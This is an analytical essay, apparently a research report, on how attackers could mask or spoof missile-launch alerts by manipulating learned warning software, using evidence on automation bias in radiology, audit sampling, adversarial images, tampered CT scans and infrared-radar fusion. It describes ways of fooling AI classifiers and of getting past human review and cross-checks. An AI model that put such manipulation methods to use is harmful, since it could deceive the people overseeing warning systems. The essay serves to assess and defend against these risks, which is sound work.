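In those experiments, people who followed wrong advice saw it and could have rejected it. When an alert is masked, the officer may have nothing to reject, because the software has discarded a real launch or ranked it low and the shift looks normal.

Failing to act because no advice came is an omission error. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the West Point experiment could not measure these errors. Cadets who received no recommendation answered only once, so the researchers could not see whether the lack of one changed anyone's mind. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where radiologists have worked for decades with software that marks suspicious areas on a scan and sometimes leaves a cancer unmarked.

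### Hidden, ranked low or explained away

Whether an officer can notice a suppressed alert depends on where in the warning chain it was suppressed. Suppose an infrared satellite records the heat of a missile leaving its silo, but an attacker has found a way to make the software on the ground classify the launch as harmless.

That software might be a filter that removes the track before anyone sees it. The officer's screen then shows no sign of the launch, and any clue has to come from elsewhere, such as a call from another site or a radar report of an object that no satellite appears to have detected. A crew might also notice that an expected event is missing. According to Hayes, the 2011 warning instruction has a category for domestic and cooperative launches that American sensors will probably detect. If a crew knows that a rocket is due to leave Florida and sees nothing, it learns that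 something in the chain has failed. This helps catch ordinary faults, but an attacker would presumably not suppress alerts for scheduled launches. A running count of hidden tracks would add little, since one more among 170 or so a day would not stand out.

The software might instead display the track with a low score. The officer can then open it and look at the measurements, and a heat source climbing steadily away from a known missile field should look odd beside a label such as "sunlight". This is close to the arrangement that Northrop Grumman's Stengel described to C4ISRNET. It fails if the officer never opens the track, or opens it and believes the label. The officer has little time to open the track and question its label, because a rocket motor burns for only a few minutes.

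Alternatively, the main display might show the track correctly while a written summary beside it reports nothing unusual. Language software that summarizes incoming reports could make this error if an attacker had planted misleading text among them. In this case, the officer has the information needed to contradict the software.

But people do overlook things in plain view. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for small growths. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average growth, and about 83 percent of the radiologists did not notice it. Warning officers are looking for launches, so a launch should be less unexpected to them than the gorilla was to the radiologists. A crew busy with something else, such as a barrage of short-range missiles, is more like the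 radiologists, and an attacker could choose that moment.

### Auditing what the filter hides

As a safeguard, people could check a random sample of the tracks the filter discards. Suppose it discards 5,200 a month, the number implied by the Space Force's figures for False Track Reduction. The table shows the probability that the sample would include a masked launch.

| Share of hidden tracks audited | Checks per day | Chance of sampling a single masked launch | Chance of sampling at least one of ten |
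|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | about 2 | 1 percent | about 10 percent |
| 10 percent | about 17 | 10 percent | about 65 percent |
| 50 percent | about 87 | 50 percent | more than 99 percent |
| 100 percent | about 173 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

If the crew audited 1 percent of the hidden tracks, they would check 52 tracks a month and miss a single masked launch 99 times out of 100. Auditing half the hidden tracks would raise the chance of catching it to 50 percent, but would also take half the labour that the filter saved.

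The checks would also have to happen within minutes. An auditor who checks the sample at the end of a shift might not find an intercontinental missile's track until hours after the missile had landed. Holding tracks back until someone has inspected them is also unattractive, because it adds delay. Sodders quotes Anita McCorvey, whose team proposed the filter, as insisting that data "must be processed in the blink of an eye."

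A live audit is more likely to catch a large attack. If an enemy launched 100 missiles and the software hid them all, a 1 percent sample would have about a 63 percent chance of including at least one. The attacker would also need the deception to work on every missile. Masking therefore seems more plausible for one or a few missiles, perhaps aimed at a command post or a radar shortly before a larger attack.

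Random audits are also slow to find ordinary misses. Even if the filter hid all five or so of the real events in a month, a 1 percent audit would turn up a real launch only about once every year and a half. Crews would learn of a fault that bad much sooner, for instance from news of missile strikes whose launches they had not seen. But a fault that affected only one rare type of missile could go unnoticed for years.

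A more efficient test is to feed the system events that the testers have already identified. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) describes slipping 100 old breast X-rays with known diagnoses into a hospital's normal work over nine months, and suggests making this a routine audit. A warning service could send recorded or simulated launches through its filter every day and count how many reach the screen. It would need to keep them strictly separate from live warning, because a simulated attack on live displays caused the false alarm of November 1979. These tests would reveal only the weaknesses that the testers thought to look for.

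### Relying on silence

Research on alarms distinguishes two kinds of trust. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to take the action an alert calls for, and reliance as the tendency not to act as long as no alert comes. Joachim Meyer had proposed the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. An attacker can exploit compliance by spoofing an alert and reliance by masking one.

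In principle, compliance should depend on how often alerts are true, and reliance on how often silence is. With *p*, *d* and *f* again standing for the chances of an attack, of detecting one and of a false alert, the chance that an attack is under way despite the system's silence is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

In the earlier illustration of a crisis, the chance of attack is 1 percent, the detection rate is 99 percent and the false-alert rate is 0.1 percent, so silence leaves about a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack. If an adversary could mask half of all attacks, *d* would fall to about 50 percent and that chance would rise to about 1 in 200. This is about a fiftyfold increase, yet an officer who relied on silence would still be right 99.5 percent of the time. In calm periods the difference would be too small to notice. A long record of silences that proved correct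 is therefore almost no evidence that an adversary cannot mask an attack.

People can learn to distrust an alarm's silence if they have good reason to. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students steer a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. One group's alarm stayed silent during 32 of the 40 failures. Another group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without one. The researchers told both groups in advance which kind of error to expect.

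The students whose alarm missed failures checked the gauge themselves and overlooked only 5 percent of the failures it missed. But they steered less accurately, with an average error of 182, compared with 98 and 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm and no alarm. Their vigilance also depended on conditions that a warning crew would lack. They knew that the alarm missed failures, it did so constantly, the gauge was always in view, and the screen showed after each trial whether they had been right.

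False alarms had a broader effect. Students whose alarm sounded too often responded to it more slowly, and they also steered worse while it was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. A filter that removed most false tracks could therefore lead crews to trust both the remaining alerts and the periods without alerts. The students who had the most false alarms were also the worst at detecting failures, so this is not a reason to keep false alarms.

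### Looking for something rare

Even without software, people tend to miss things they seldom find. Evans and colleagues slipped 100 X-rays, 50 of them with cancer, into a hospital's daily work. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising an inserted case. They missed 30 percent of the inserted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent.

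All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. Radiologists in the clinic probably missed them because people who rarely find what they are looking for stop searching sooner and demand stronger evidence before they report it. The comparison is imperfect because the clinic and the laboratory differed in other ways, but if anything, one would expect radiologists to be more careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were waiting for a diagnosis.

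The effect appears to be larger for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs examined millions of searches in *The ultra-rare-item effect*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players in a game with 78 kinds of illegal item spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

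According to the Space Force's figures, about 0.08 percent of potential missile events are real, which would put them in the rarest group. If a filter removed 80 percent of the false ones, real events would make up about 0.4 percent of the tracks still on display. Crews should then be better at recognising the launches that get through, which is an argument for the filter. But a masked launch would be among the tracks the software had set aside, where real events would be even rarer than on today's screens, and that rarity would make the launch harder for an officer checking those tracks to find.

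Some laboratory misses seem to come from haste, because people correct them when given the chance. But *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* describes the rare-target effect as resistant to a wide range of remedies. Accurate computer aids are one remedy that does reduce it. A crew that adopts one for this reason benefits, but also comes to depend on it for the events that people are worst at finding unaided.

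### When the aid leaves a cancer unmarked

The most direct evidence on missed alerts comes from computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a breast X-ray. A radiologist or other trained reader examines the marked X-ray and decides whether to recall the patient for further tests. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports a study in which 20 readers examined 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers chose cases on which the software had done badly. It had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked 11 in the wrong place and left 9 with no marks at all.

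Readers correctly recalled patients with cancers that the software had not marked in 21 percent of decisions. The researchers suspected that these cancers were simply hard to see, so they showed the same cases to 19 other readers without the software's output. Those readers were right 46 percent of the time. For cancers that the software had marked in the wrong place, readers were right 53 percent of the time with the output and 66 percent without it.

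Six of the cancers were probably undetectable on an X-ray. Without them, the gap for unmarked cancers remained large, at 33 percent with the aid and 54 percent without. But this comparison rests on only five cancers, and the researchers had not assigned readers to the two groups at random. The aided readers also did somewhat worse on correctly marked cancers (81 percent against 90), where the software should have helped them. That difference was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the unaided group may have been better readers, which would explain part of the gap.

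The readers had instructions to look at the films as usual before consulting the software, but their scores were still low.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have cut their search short when they saw no marks, or they may have spotted something doubtful and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. The second would be especially troubling in missile warning, where an officer could see a real launch and dismiss it because the software had raised no alert.

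Readers had reason to rely on the absence of marks. The software placed about two marks on an average case, and most were false alarms, so a missing mark could be more informative than a mark. Many readers also failed to notice that the software had become much less reliable. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought its marks were more useful than in an earlier trial because fewer were distracting. A warning crew might similarly welcome a display with unusually few alerts without suspecting that an attacker had suppressed some.

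Results from ordinary medical practice are less dramatic. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) examined about 626,000 screenings by 271 American radiologists. The radiologists found 85.3 percent of cancers with the software and 87.3 percent without it, a difference small enough to be chance. The 107 radiologists who worked both ways found 83.3 percent with the software and 89.6 percent without it.

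Lehman and colleagues urge caution about this last result because it comes from a subgroup. They also did not separate the cancers that the software had marked from those it had missed, so the decrease cannot be attributed to missing marks. They cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to report certain visible growths if the software had left them unmarked. Together, the studies make it likely that a detection aid's failure to flag something can keep people from making correct judgements, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

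### Newer medical software

Medical software has improved greatly since then, but researchers have still studied wrong advice more than missing advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that resembles the low-score case. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced.

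Those figures cover all wrong ratings, not only those that made a cancer look harmless. They show that experts who can see the whole image will often still accept a wrong label. An officer who opens a low-scored track would be in much the same position. Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the software's rating was wrong.

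*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that people reading brain scans for aneurysms relied heavily on the AI to find them. It did not test what happened when the AI missed one, but it raises the possibility that readers would then miss more themselves.

But people do not always defer to machines, even when they know the machine is good. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human reader gave a second opinion after either an AI system or another person had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. However, this AI's main weakness was false alarms, and readers may have rejected those more often than they caught its misses.

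Software also finds things that people overlook. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency head scans, 176 of which showed bleeding in the skull. Two radiologists both missed eight of the bleeds, each of which at least one program detected. If no adversary were manipulating it, learned software in missile warning might likewise prevent more missed launches than it caused.

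### From the clinic to the warning centre

Like the screening readers, warning crews are experts for whom real events are rare, and most of what their software flags is harmless. The absence of an alert therefore probably has some influence on them too. The exact percentages may not apply to them, partly because many of the cancers were faint even to experienced eyes, whereas the exhaust of an intercontinental missile is very bright. An officer who looked at unfiltered infrared data would probably notice such a launch more often than the readers noticed unmarked cancers. Shorter-range missiles burn for less time and would be easier to overlook, and an attacker would try to make any launch ambiguous.

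The tasks also differ in timing. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the expert chooses to move on. In older vigilance research, people watched for signals that came and went, and they too missed more of them when signals were rare. Missile warning has elements of both, since a track may remain on the screen after the heat that produced it has faded. Unlike a lone image reader, a crew has colleagues at other sites who may be watching the same region, but this helps only if the manipulated software has not given them all the same display.

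Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. An officer with a doubtful track might therefore feel safer saying nothing. But the theatre rules Hayes quotes state that "a missed missile event constitutes mission failure," which should make operators reluctant to withhold a track they can see. The rule cannot help if the software has removed the track.

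Training may help with the low-scored track and the misleading summary. The students in the gauge experiment overrode nearly all of their alarm's misses once they knew to expect them. Exercises could teach crews to expect misses too, by including launches that the software deliberately hides or downgrades. For a fully hidden track, exercises would teach officers only that they need another source, which the armed forces would still have to provide.

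### Keeping the data on screen

One could reply that the system need not delete suspect tracks. Sodders reports that the Space Force planned to add False Track Reduction to its existing system "without disruption to existing mission processing algorithms." The older software would presumably still form every track, so the suspect ones could be shown in a corner of the screen or on a second monitor.

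Letting officers see suppressed tracks would be a real improvement, because somebody might then find a launch that would otherwise stay hidden. But the screening readers had the complete films and still missed most of the unmarked cancers. Checking another 173 tracks a day would also take attention from other work, as the joystick task showed. The software is meant to spare crews that effort, so they would probably look less and less over time.

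A narrower rule might preserve more of the benefit. For example, operators could set the filter never to hide a track that starts in a known missile field, whatever its score. Officers would then see a launch from one of those fields even if the software mistook it for sunlight, unless an attacker had also changed the track's apparent starting point. The rule would do little for missiles on submarines or trucks, which have no fixed launch site.

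Other sensors may also detect the launch. According to Hayes, the 2011 instruction gives satellite coverage of a region its top rating only if two satellites can see the whole region from different angles. A trick that works from one angle may fail from another, unless the same learned component processes both views and makes the same mistake. A radar could also detect the missile later in its flight.

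But if a masked launch were detected only by radar, leaders could lose 10 to 15 minutes of an already short warning period, going by Cold War warning times. Officers might also distrust the radar, because anyone who reasoned as crews rightly did in 1979 and 1980 would treat the apparent lack of a satellite detection as evidence against a true radar report.

### When a late warning matters

The strongest reply is that a late or missing warning may not change the outcome for a country whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike. Brookings (2019) describes mutually assured destruction as a condition in which neither side can avoid unacceptable damage in a nuclear war, no matter who strikes first. A country with missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate hours or days later, even if the enemy hid the launch. The United States also has satellite sensors that detect nuclear explosions,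 so it would not need the missile warning system to know it had been attacked.

A missed launch is also less likely than a false alarm to start a war by accident, since somebody must already have fired a missile. Acton argues in *Is It a Nuke?* that mistaking a nuclear weapon for a conventional one can increase the risk of escalation before launch, but not afterward. The same logic suggests that an officer who does not know about an attack will not overreact to it.

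These are good reasons to rank masked alerts below spoofed ones as a cause of accidental nuclear war. Masked alerts can still do harm, because retaliation is only one use of warning. The instruction that Hayes analyses also lists "force survival" among the decisions that warning supports. Bombers and command aircraft need time to take off. If the undisclosed launch were aimed at a capital, it might kill the leaders with authority to give the submarines orders, even if the submarines survived. In a regional war, soldiers who received no warning would not take cover.

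A masked alert does much more harm to a state that plans to launch its missiles on warning, before the incoming warheads can destroy them. The whole plan depends on the warning, and without it the state could lose a large part of its land-based force on the ground. This matters most for a country with few missiles or few submarines.

Chinese writers seem to have taken this danger seriously. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* recounts Lora Saalman's 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese-language technical texts on AI, which found that the texts were mainly concerned with false negatives, meaning real events that a system fails to detect. American military analysts had a different emphasis. The EastWest Institute's interview *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* connects the Chinese concern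 with fear of an American first strike. In it, Saalman also warns that shorter decision times and reliance on many outside sources of information could allow "manipulation by external malicious actors."

Technical papers are imperfect evidence of nuclear policy. An engineer writing about target recognition may worry about misses only because the task is to find targets. But a Chinese military textbook has a similar emphasis. The Jamestown Foundation reports that the 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* emphasises rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert, and contains very little about false alarms. Jamestown also finds signs that China's safeguards are evolving, so the textbook may not describe current practice.

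American policy gives Chinese planners some reason for the concern. According to Brookings, the United States has resisted accepting mutual vulnerability with China and has sought capabilities to limit the damage it would suffer in a nuclear war. Destroying an opponent's missiles before they launch is one way to limit damage, and it would work better if the opponent did not see the attack coming.

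A government that fears missing a launch can make its warning system more sensitive or tell its officers to act on weaker signals. Either change would produce more false reports and make spoofing easier, since a less convincing forgery would be enough. False alerts could therefore become more dangerous in a crisis if an adversary can mask launches, or even if the government mistakenly believes the adversary can. This danger is greatest for a state that expects to lose its missiles if it waits, so China's choice of settings matters to the United States as well, though neither country publishes its settings.

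## Whether officers have evidence the attacker has not touched

Officers who doubt the software can check its output against another source, such as the satellite's own measurements or a radar report. This helps only if the attacker has not altered that source too. An officer who checks a false alert against the false data that produced it will find that the two agree, and may become more confident in the alert.

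### Fooling the model or changing the data

Some manipulations fool only the learned component. For example, faint noise added to a photograph of a bear can make a classifier report a truck while a person still sees a bear. Other manipulations change the content. If someone convincingly edits a truck into the photograph, both the person and the classifier will correctly report that the picture shows a truck.

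Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction for medical images in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. They argue that a radiologist may easily catch the effect of added noise, because the software's diagnosis will not match what the scan visibly shows. Substituting a different scan is also risky for the attacker, since the patient's history and earlier scans may contradict it. It is much harder to catch an attacker who changes only the part of a real scan that matters for the diagnosis.

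In missile warning, software might score glinting sunlight as a launch, although an officer who looked at the heat measurements would see nothing like a rocket. The officer then has independent evidence, provided the display shows the measurements and not just a track symbol with a score. But if the attacker has altered the measurements on their way from the satellite, the officer sees only the same altered data that the software scored.

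### The chance of getting past both

The chance that a spoofed alert gets past both the model and the officer is

P(spoof passes) = P(model fooled) × P(officer accepts, given that the model was fooled)

Suppose half of an attacker's attempts fool the model. If the officer judges separate data and accepts one in ten of those, 0.5 × 0.1 = 5 percent of all attempts succeed. If the officer sees the same altered data as the model and accepts eight in ten, 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent succeed. The model is equally weak in both cases, and the officer may be equally skilled.

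The words "given that the model was fooled" matter because testers may otherwise measure the two failure rates separately and multiply them. If 50 of 100 altered inputs fool the model, and the officer accepts 40 of those but only 4 of the other 50, the officer's overall acceptance rate is 44 percent. Multiplying that by the model's 50 percent failure rate gives 22 percent, but 40 percent of the inputs fool both the model and the officer. Whatever makes an input convincing to software may also make it convincing to a person, and testers can't see this if they measure the two rates separately.

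For a masked alert, the last term becomes the chance that the officer also misses the launch. That chance is close to 1 if a filter has removed the track and no other source reports the launch.

### Tampered scans

Some measurements of the officer's term come from radiology, where researchers have shown the same tampered scans to specialists and to software. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky and colleagues (2019) trained a program to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists and a prize-winning cancer detection model then examined 80 scans, 60 of them altered. The radiologists did not know about the tampering. On the untouched scans, they missed one cancer in 30 readings and never diagnosed cancer in a healthy patient.

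The 30 scans with added tumours fooled the model every time, and they fooled the radiologists in 89 of 90 readings. The chance that a specialist accepted the forgery, given that it had fooled the model, was therefore about 99 percent. Where the program had removed the tumours, the radiologists saw no cancer in 81 of 90 readings, and the model saw none in 26 of 30 scans. (The paper's summary gives the removals a higher success rate, 95.8 percent, which is hard to reconcile with these counts.)

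The radiologists spent about ten minutes on each scan, so lack of time does not explain the result. Even after learning about the attack, they were still fooled by added tumours 70 percent of the time and by removed ones 90 percent of the time, and they also wrongly suspected some untouched scans.

The quality of the forgery mattered a great deal. When the researchers pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, one radiologist identified all ten as fakes but also rejected three of ten genuine scans. An officer may likewise catch a clumsy forgery in the data itself.

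Zhou and colleagues found a less extreme result with breast X-rays. Their alterations fooled a diagnostic model in 69.1 percent of the cases it had first read correctly. Removing signs of cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting them worked in 209 of 319. Five breast specialists, asked only to tell real images from altered ones, spotted between 29 and 71 percent of the fakes. If the model's failures and the specialists' were unrelated, roughly 20 to 49 percent of the altered images would fool both. The true share would be higher if the same images tended to fool both, but the published results do not show whether they did.

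The specialists then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images and took a similar test. Two improved at spotting fakes, two stayed about the same, and the least experienced became worse, so the average rose only from 46 to 49 percent. One of the two who improved also went from recognising 65 percent of real images to 49 percent. General suspicion is a poor substitute for evidence because it also makes people doubt true reports.

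More recent work uses ordinary commercial image generators. RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) reports that only 41 percent of 17 radiologists noticed anything artificial before they learned some of the X-rays were fake. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75 percent accuracy on average. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, gave two generators a healthy person's X-ray and a written description of a disease to add. Four radiologists recognised 92 percent of the real X-rays but only 34 percent of the fakes.

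These studies probably overstate the danger to missile warning in one respect. Mirsky and colleagues could alter scans because the hospital they tested sent them over its network without effective encryption, and military links are presumably much better protected. But the studies may also understate the danger, because a forger must get a lot of anatomical detail right in a CT scan, whereas an officer may see only a line on a map and a few numbers.

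### More readers of the same data

Adding people helps if they make different mistakes. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists working alone recognised 86 percent of real X-rays and 74 percent of synthetic ones, but when they voted their accuracy rose to 96.7 percent. The synthetic X-rays had visible flaws, for example in the bones, and one reader could notice a flaw that another had missed.

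Majority voting fails when most readers are likely to miss the fake. Suppose three readers each spot 34 percent of fakes, as in Wang and colleagues' study, and judge independently. A majority would spot only 27 percent, fewer than one reader alone. If one reader's doubt were enough to reject an image, the three would catch 71 percent of fakes but also reject about 21 percent of real images, which a warning centre could not easily accept.

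Agreement can also be misleading. Mirsky and colleagues measured agreement among the three radiologists and the model at 0.84, where 1 is perfect. They took this as a sign that more radiologists would probably not have changed the result. But the readers agreed so well partly because the tampering had fooled nearly all of them in the same way, and four command posts reading the same altered data would also agree.

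### Noise that affects people too

There is some evidence that noise added to fool a model can also mislead people who see the image only briefly. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered pictures of animals and vegetables to fool ten image classifiers, then showed them to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second. People misidentified the altered pictures more often than the originals. They also made more mistakes than when the same noise was added upside down, so the noise did more than blur the image. With unlimited time, people generally identified the animal correctly.

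Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appears to be the same experiment and put the increase in errors over the upside-down noise at 4 to 9 percentage points. They then gave people unlimited time with two nearly identical versions of a picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version that the models favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. They had to pick one of the two, which is very different from mistaking a bear for a truck.

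A stronger effect comes from models that engineers have hardened by training them on attacks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used such models to design small changes to pictures. At the largest size they tested, about 90 percent of people's answers no longer matched the original category. Changes of the same size designed with ordinary models barely affected people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular wrong answer out of nine, people gave it 60 percent of the time. The results changed little across viewing times from 0.1 to 0.8 seconds.

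If that result carried over to warning software, hardening a model would make it harder to fool, but the manipulations that still worked might be more likely to fool the officer too. In the formula, the model's term would fall and the officer's would rise, though the overall chance could still be lower.

Other evidence suggests that people and models share fewer errors than this implies. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović et al., 2020) found that people agreed only weakly with models on adversarial images, and that agreement fell almost to chance when the study controlled for superficial clues and the choice of answers on offer. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper et al., 2026) tested hardened models on 1,008 images, each generated so that two of the models confidently disagreed. Sixty people chose between the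 two answers, with no time limit. Each of the four models matched a person's choice about half the time, which is no better than chance, while the majority view of the other people matched it 85 to 87 percent of the time.

Those images were the hardest cases for the models concerned. Seventeen other hardened models, which were not used to make the images, agreed with people 67 percent of the time, while people agreed with each other 81 percent of the time. So even a hardened model makes many mistakes that people do not share, and an officer who can read the original data remains a useful check on them. The tampered scans are a more serious precedent than the brief-viewing results, which have little direct bearing on a warning crew because it has minutes rather than fractions of a second.

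### Infrared and radar

The main protection against altered data is dual phenomenology, the pairing of infrared satellites with radar. An attacker trying to deceive both sensors from outside would need an object that gives off heat like a rocket and reflects radar like a missile, along a matching path. The simplest such object is a real rocket. In 1995, a Norwegian research rocket looked like a missile to a radar crew because its early flight resembled a missile's.

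Stereo coverage, in which two satellites watch from different angles, can locate a launch in three dimensions but gives weaker protection because both satellites measure heat. A source with a heat signature like a launch's would appear to be a launch in the data from both. The 2011 instruction that Hayes analyses bases its ratings of strategic warning coverage on infrared and radar together.

Even a good strategic rating can leave gaps in coverage. Under the instruction, a sensor system is "green" if it covers at least 75 percent of the threat area, "yellow" if it covers at least 25 percent but less than 75 percent, and "red" if it covers less than 25 percent. Infrared and radar could both be green while a quarter of the area had no radar coverage. An attacker who knew which quarter would have only one kind of sensor to deceive there.

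Officers may also lack a second kind of sensor for checking reports of regional missiles. The early-warning radars in the instruction mainly watch for attacks on North America, so a short-range missile fired elsewhere might never come into their view. Theatre crews rely mainly on infrared. Hayes also doubts that a system focused on ballistic missiles can track cruise missiles and drones, which fly quite differently.

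### Before the radar can see it

Satellites can detect a launch almost at once, but ground radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the radar's horizon. Going by Cold War warning times, a crew that gave its first verdict six or seven minutes after an intercontinental launch would have had to wait another eight or nine minutes before any radar could confirm it. Newer radars may confirm a launch somewhat sooner, though the curve of the Earth still limits them. A missile from a submarine near the coast might come into radar view sooner, but it would also leave everyone less time.

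Dual phenomenology may therefore offer no protection during roughly the first half of an intercontinental missile's flight. A spoofed infrared alert could prompt protective steps in that time, even if the deception failed completely when the radars later detected nothing. An attacker who wanted a president to order a launch would need the deception to last longer.

A simple rule shows how much the radar adds when it does report. If *r* is the chance that the radar reports a missile when one is coming, and *s* the chance that it reports one when none is, then

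odds of an attack after a radar report = odds before × *r* / *s*

In the earlier illustration of a crisis with spoofing, 9 percent of alerts were genuine, or odds of 1 to 10. If the radar detects 95 percent of real missiles and gives a false report once in a thousand cases, a radar report would raise the chance of a real attack from 9 to about 99 percent. If the radar had a clear view and found nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.5 percent.

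If the attacker can make the radar report agree with the spoofed infrared alert 80 percent of the time, a confirming radar report raises the chance that the alert is real only from 9 to about 11 percent. Officers who did not know about the manipulation would still put the chance at 99 percent, so a corrupted second source could be more dangerous than having no second source.

### When one program merges the channels

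Physically deceiving both sensors is very hard, but an attacker may not need to if a single program combines their reports before anyone sees them. *Separating the hype from reality* (2025), an interview published by the Institute for Security and Technology, says that AI already helps identify threats in the sensors that feed American nuclear command and processes data from many sources into an overall picture. The Synthesis Engine would take this further in missile defence. If such a program is wrong, the officer may see one confident conclusion even though the two sensors disagreed.

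That disagreement is valuable evidence. Officers recognized the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 because they could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. A fusion program might have given the same answer, but it might also have treated the lack of detections as missing data and filled the gap with its best estimate. DIU wants the Synthesis Engine to provide "high-confidence notifications" about closely spaced objects even when the data are degraded, which is also when an officer would most want to see the uncertainty.

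The table shows what could expose a spoofed alert, depending on what the attacker has manipulated. Its entries are inferred from how the channels are connected, not from test results.

| What the attacker manipulates | Could the infrared measurements expose it? | Could a separate radar report expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| The software's label or score | Yes, if the officer can see and read them | Yes, once a real missile would be in view |
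| The infrared data on the way to the ground | Only if an unaltered copy survives | Yes, once a real missile would be in view |
| The heat that the satellite observes | Perhaps, if a second angle reveals a flaw | Yes, unless the source is a real rocket |
| The program that merges infrared and radar | Yes, if they reach the officer separately | Yes, if it reaches the officer by another route |

No person can follow hundreds of sensors at once, and a fusion program that modelled how infrared and radar reports should fit together could detect a mismatch faster than a crew. Fusion might be one of the best available defences against an attacker who can alter only one channel. It becomes dangerous when it replaces the separate channels, because nobody can then check whether the program has detected the mismatch or hidden it.

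### What separate channels would restore

Wang and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much an untouched source helps. They showed radiologists the altered X-rays they had missed again, each beside a real X-ray of the same disease, and asked which was artificial. The radiologists chose correctly 79 percent of the time for one generator and 84 percent for the other, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. Allowing for lucky guesses, the comparison exposed roughly 58 to 69 percent of the fakes they had missed.

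The test was easier than a warning officer's job. The radiologists knew that exactly one image in each pair was fake, whereas an officer with conflicting infrared and radar reports would not know which to believe, or whether one sensor had missed the event. Their results also ranged from 61 to 98 percent. Still, the same radiologists did much better on the same fakes once they had a genuine image to compare them with.

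A separate radar display would give officers such a comparison if it showed reports that had not passed through the fusion program, preferably ones processed by software with written rules or by a different learned model. Radars and satellites rely on different physics but could still share software. SciTec works on both the satellite ground system and the radar upgrades, so the armed forces would have to check what the two have in common.

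If a separate radar crew recorded its own reading before hearing about the infrared alert, the commander would have a second judgement as well as a second measurement. But telling the crew where to look may help it find a real missile, and withholding that information could waste minutes. One compromise would be to tell the crew which area to search without telling it what the satellites had reported.

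Some older arrangements already provide partial separation. According to Hayes, the instruction describes ground stations in Germany, Qatar, South Korea and Japan that received data directly from up to three satellites and processed it on site. A manipulation confined to the main control station in Colorado would not have reached them. Any deception that began with the heat the satellites observed would still have done so, and one that exploited a weakness in shared software might have.

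The instruction also has a procedure called "voice tell", in which sensor sites read their data to the Missile Warning Center in a set format. This could give the centre a radar reading without relying on a corrupted display. But crews use it when data lines or the main computers stop working, and during a deception everything would appear to work. To protect against deception, the centre would have to call the sites routinely. The person who answers would also have to read from the site's own sensor, because reading from the shared picture would add no new evidence.

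Hayes describes another human safeguard, staff called "walkers", who probably move between consoles during an event to collect and reconcile information. A walker could notice that the radar and infrared desks disagree, but not if both desks show the output of the same fusion program.

Digital signatures could protect the data between the sensor and the officer. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that a scanner sign each scan immediately, so that any later change can be detected. A satellite or radar could do the same, if it does not already. The signature would show that nobody had altered the measurement since the sensor recorded it, but the sensor would also put a valid signature on its measurement of a deceptive heat source.

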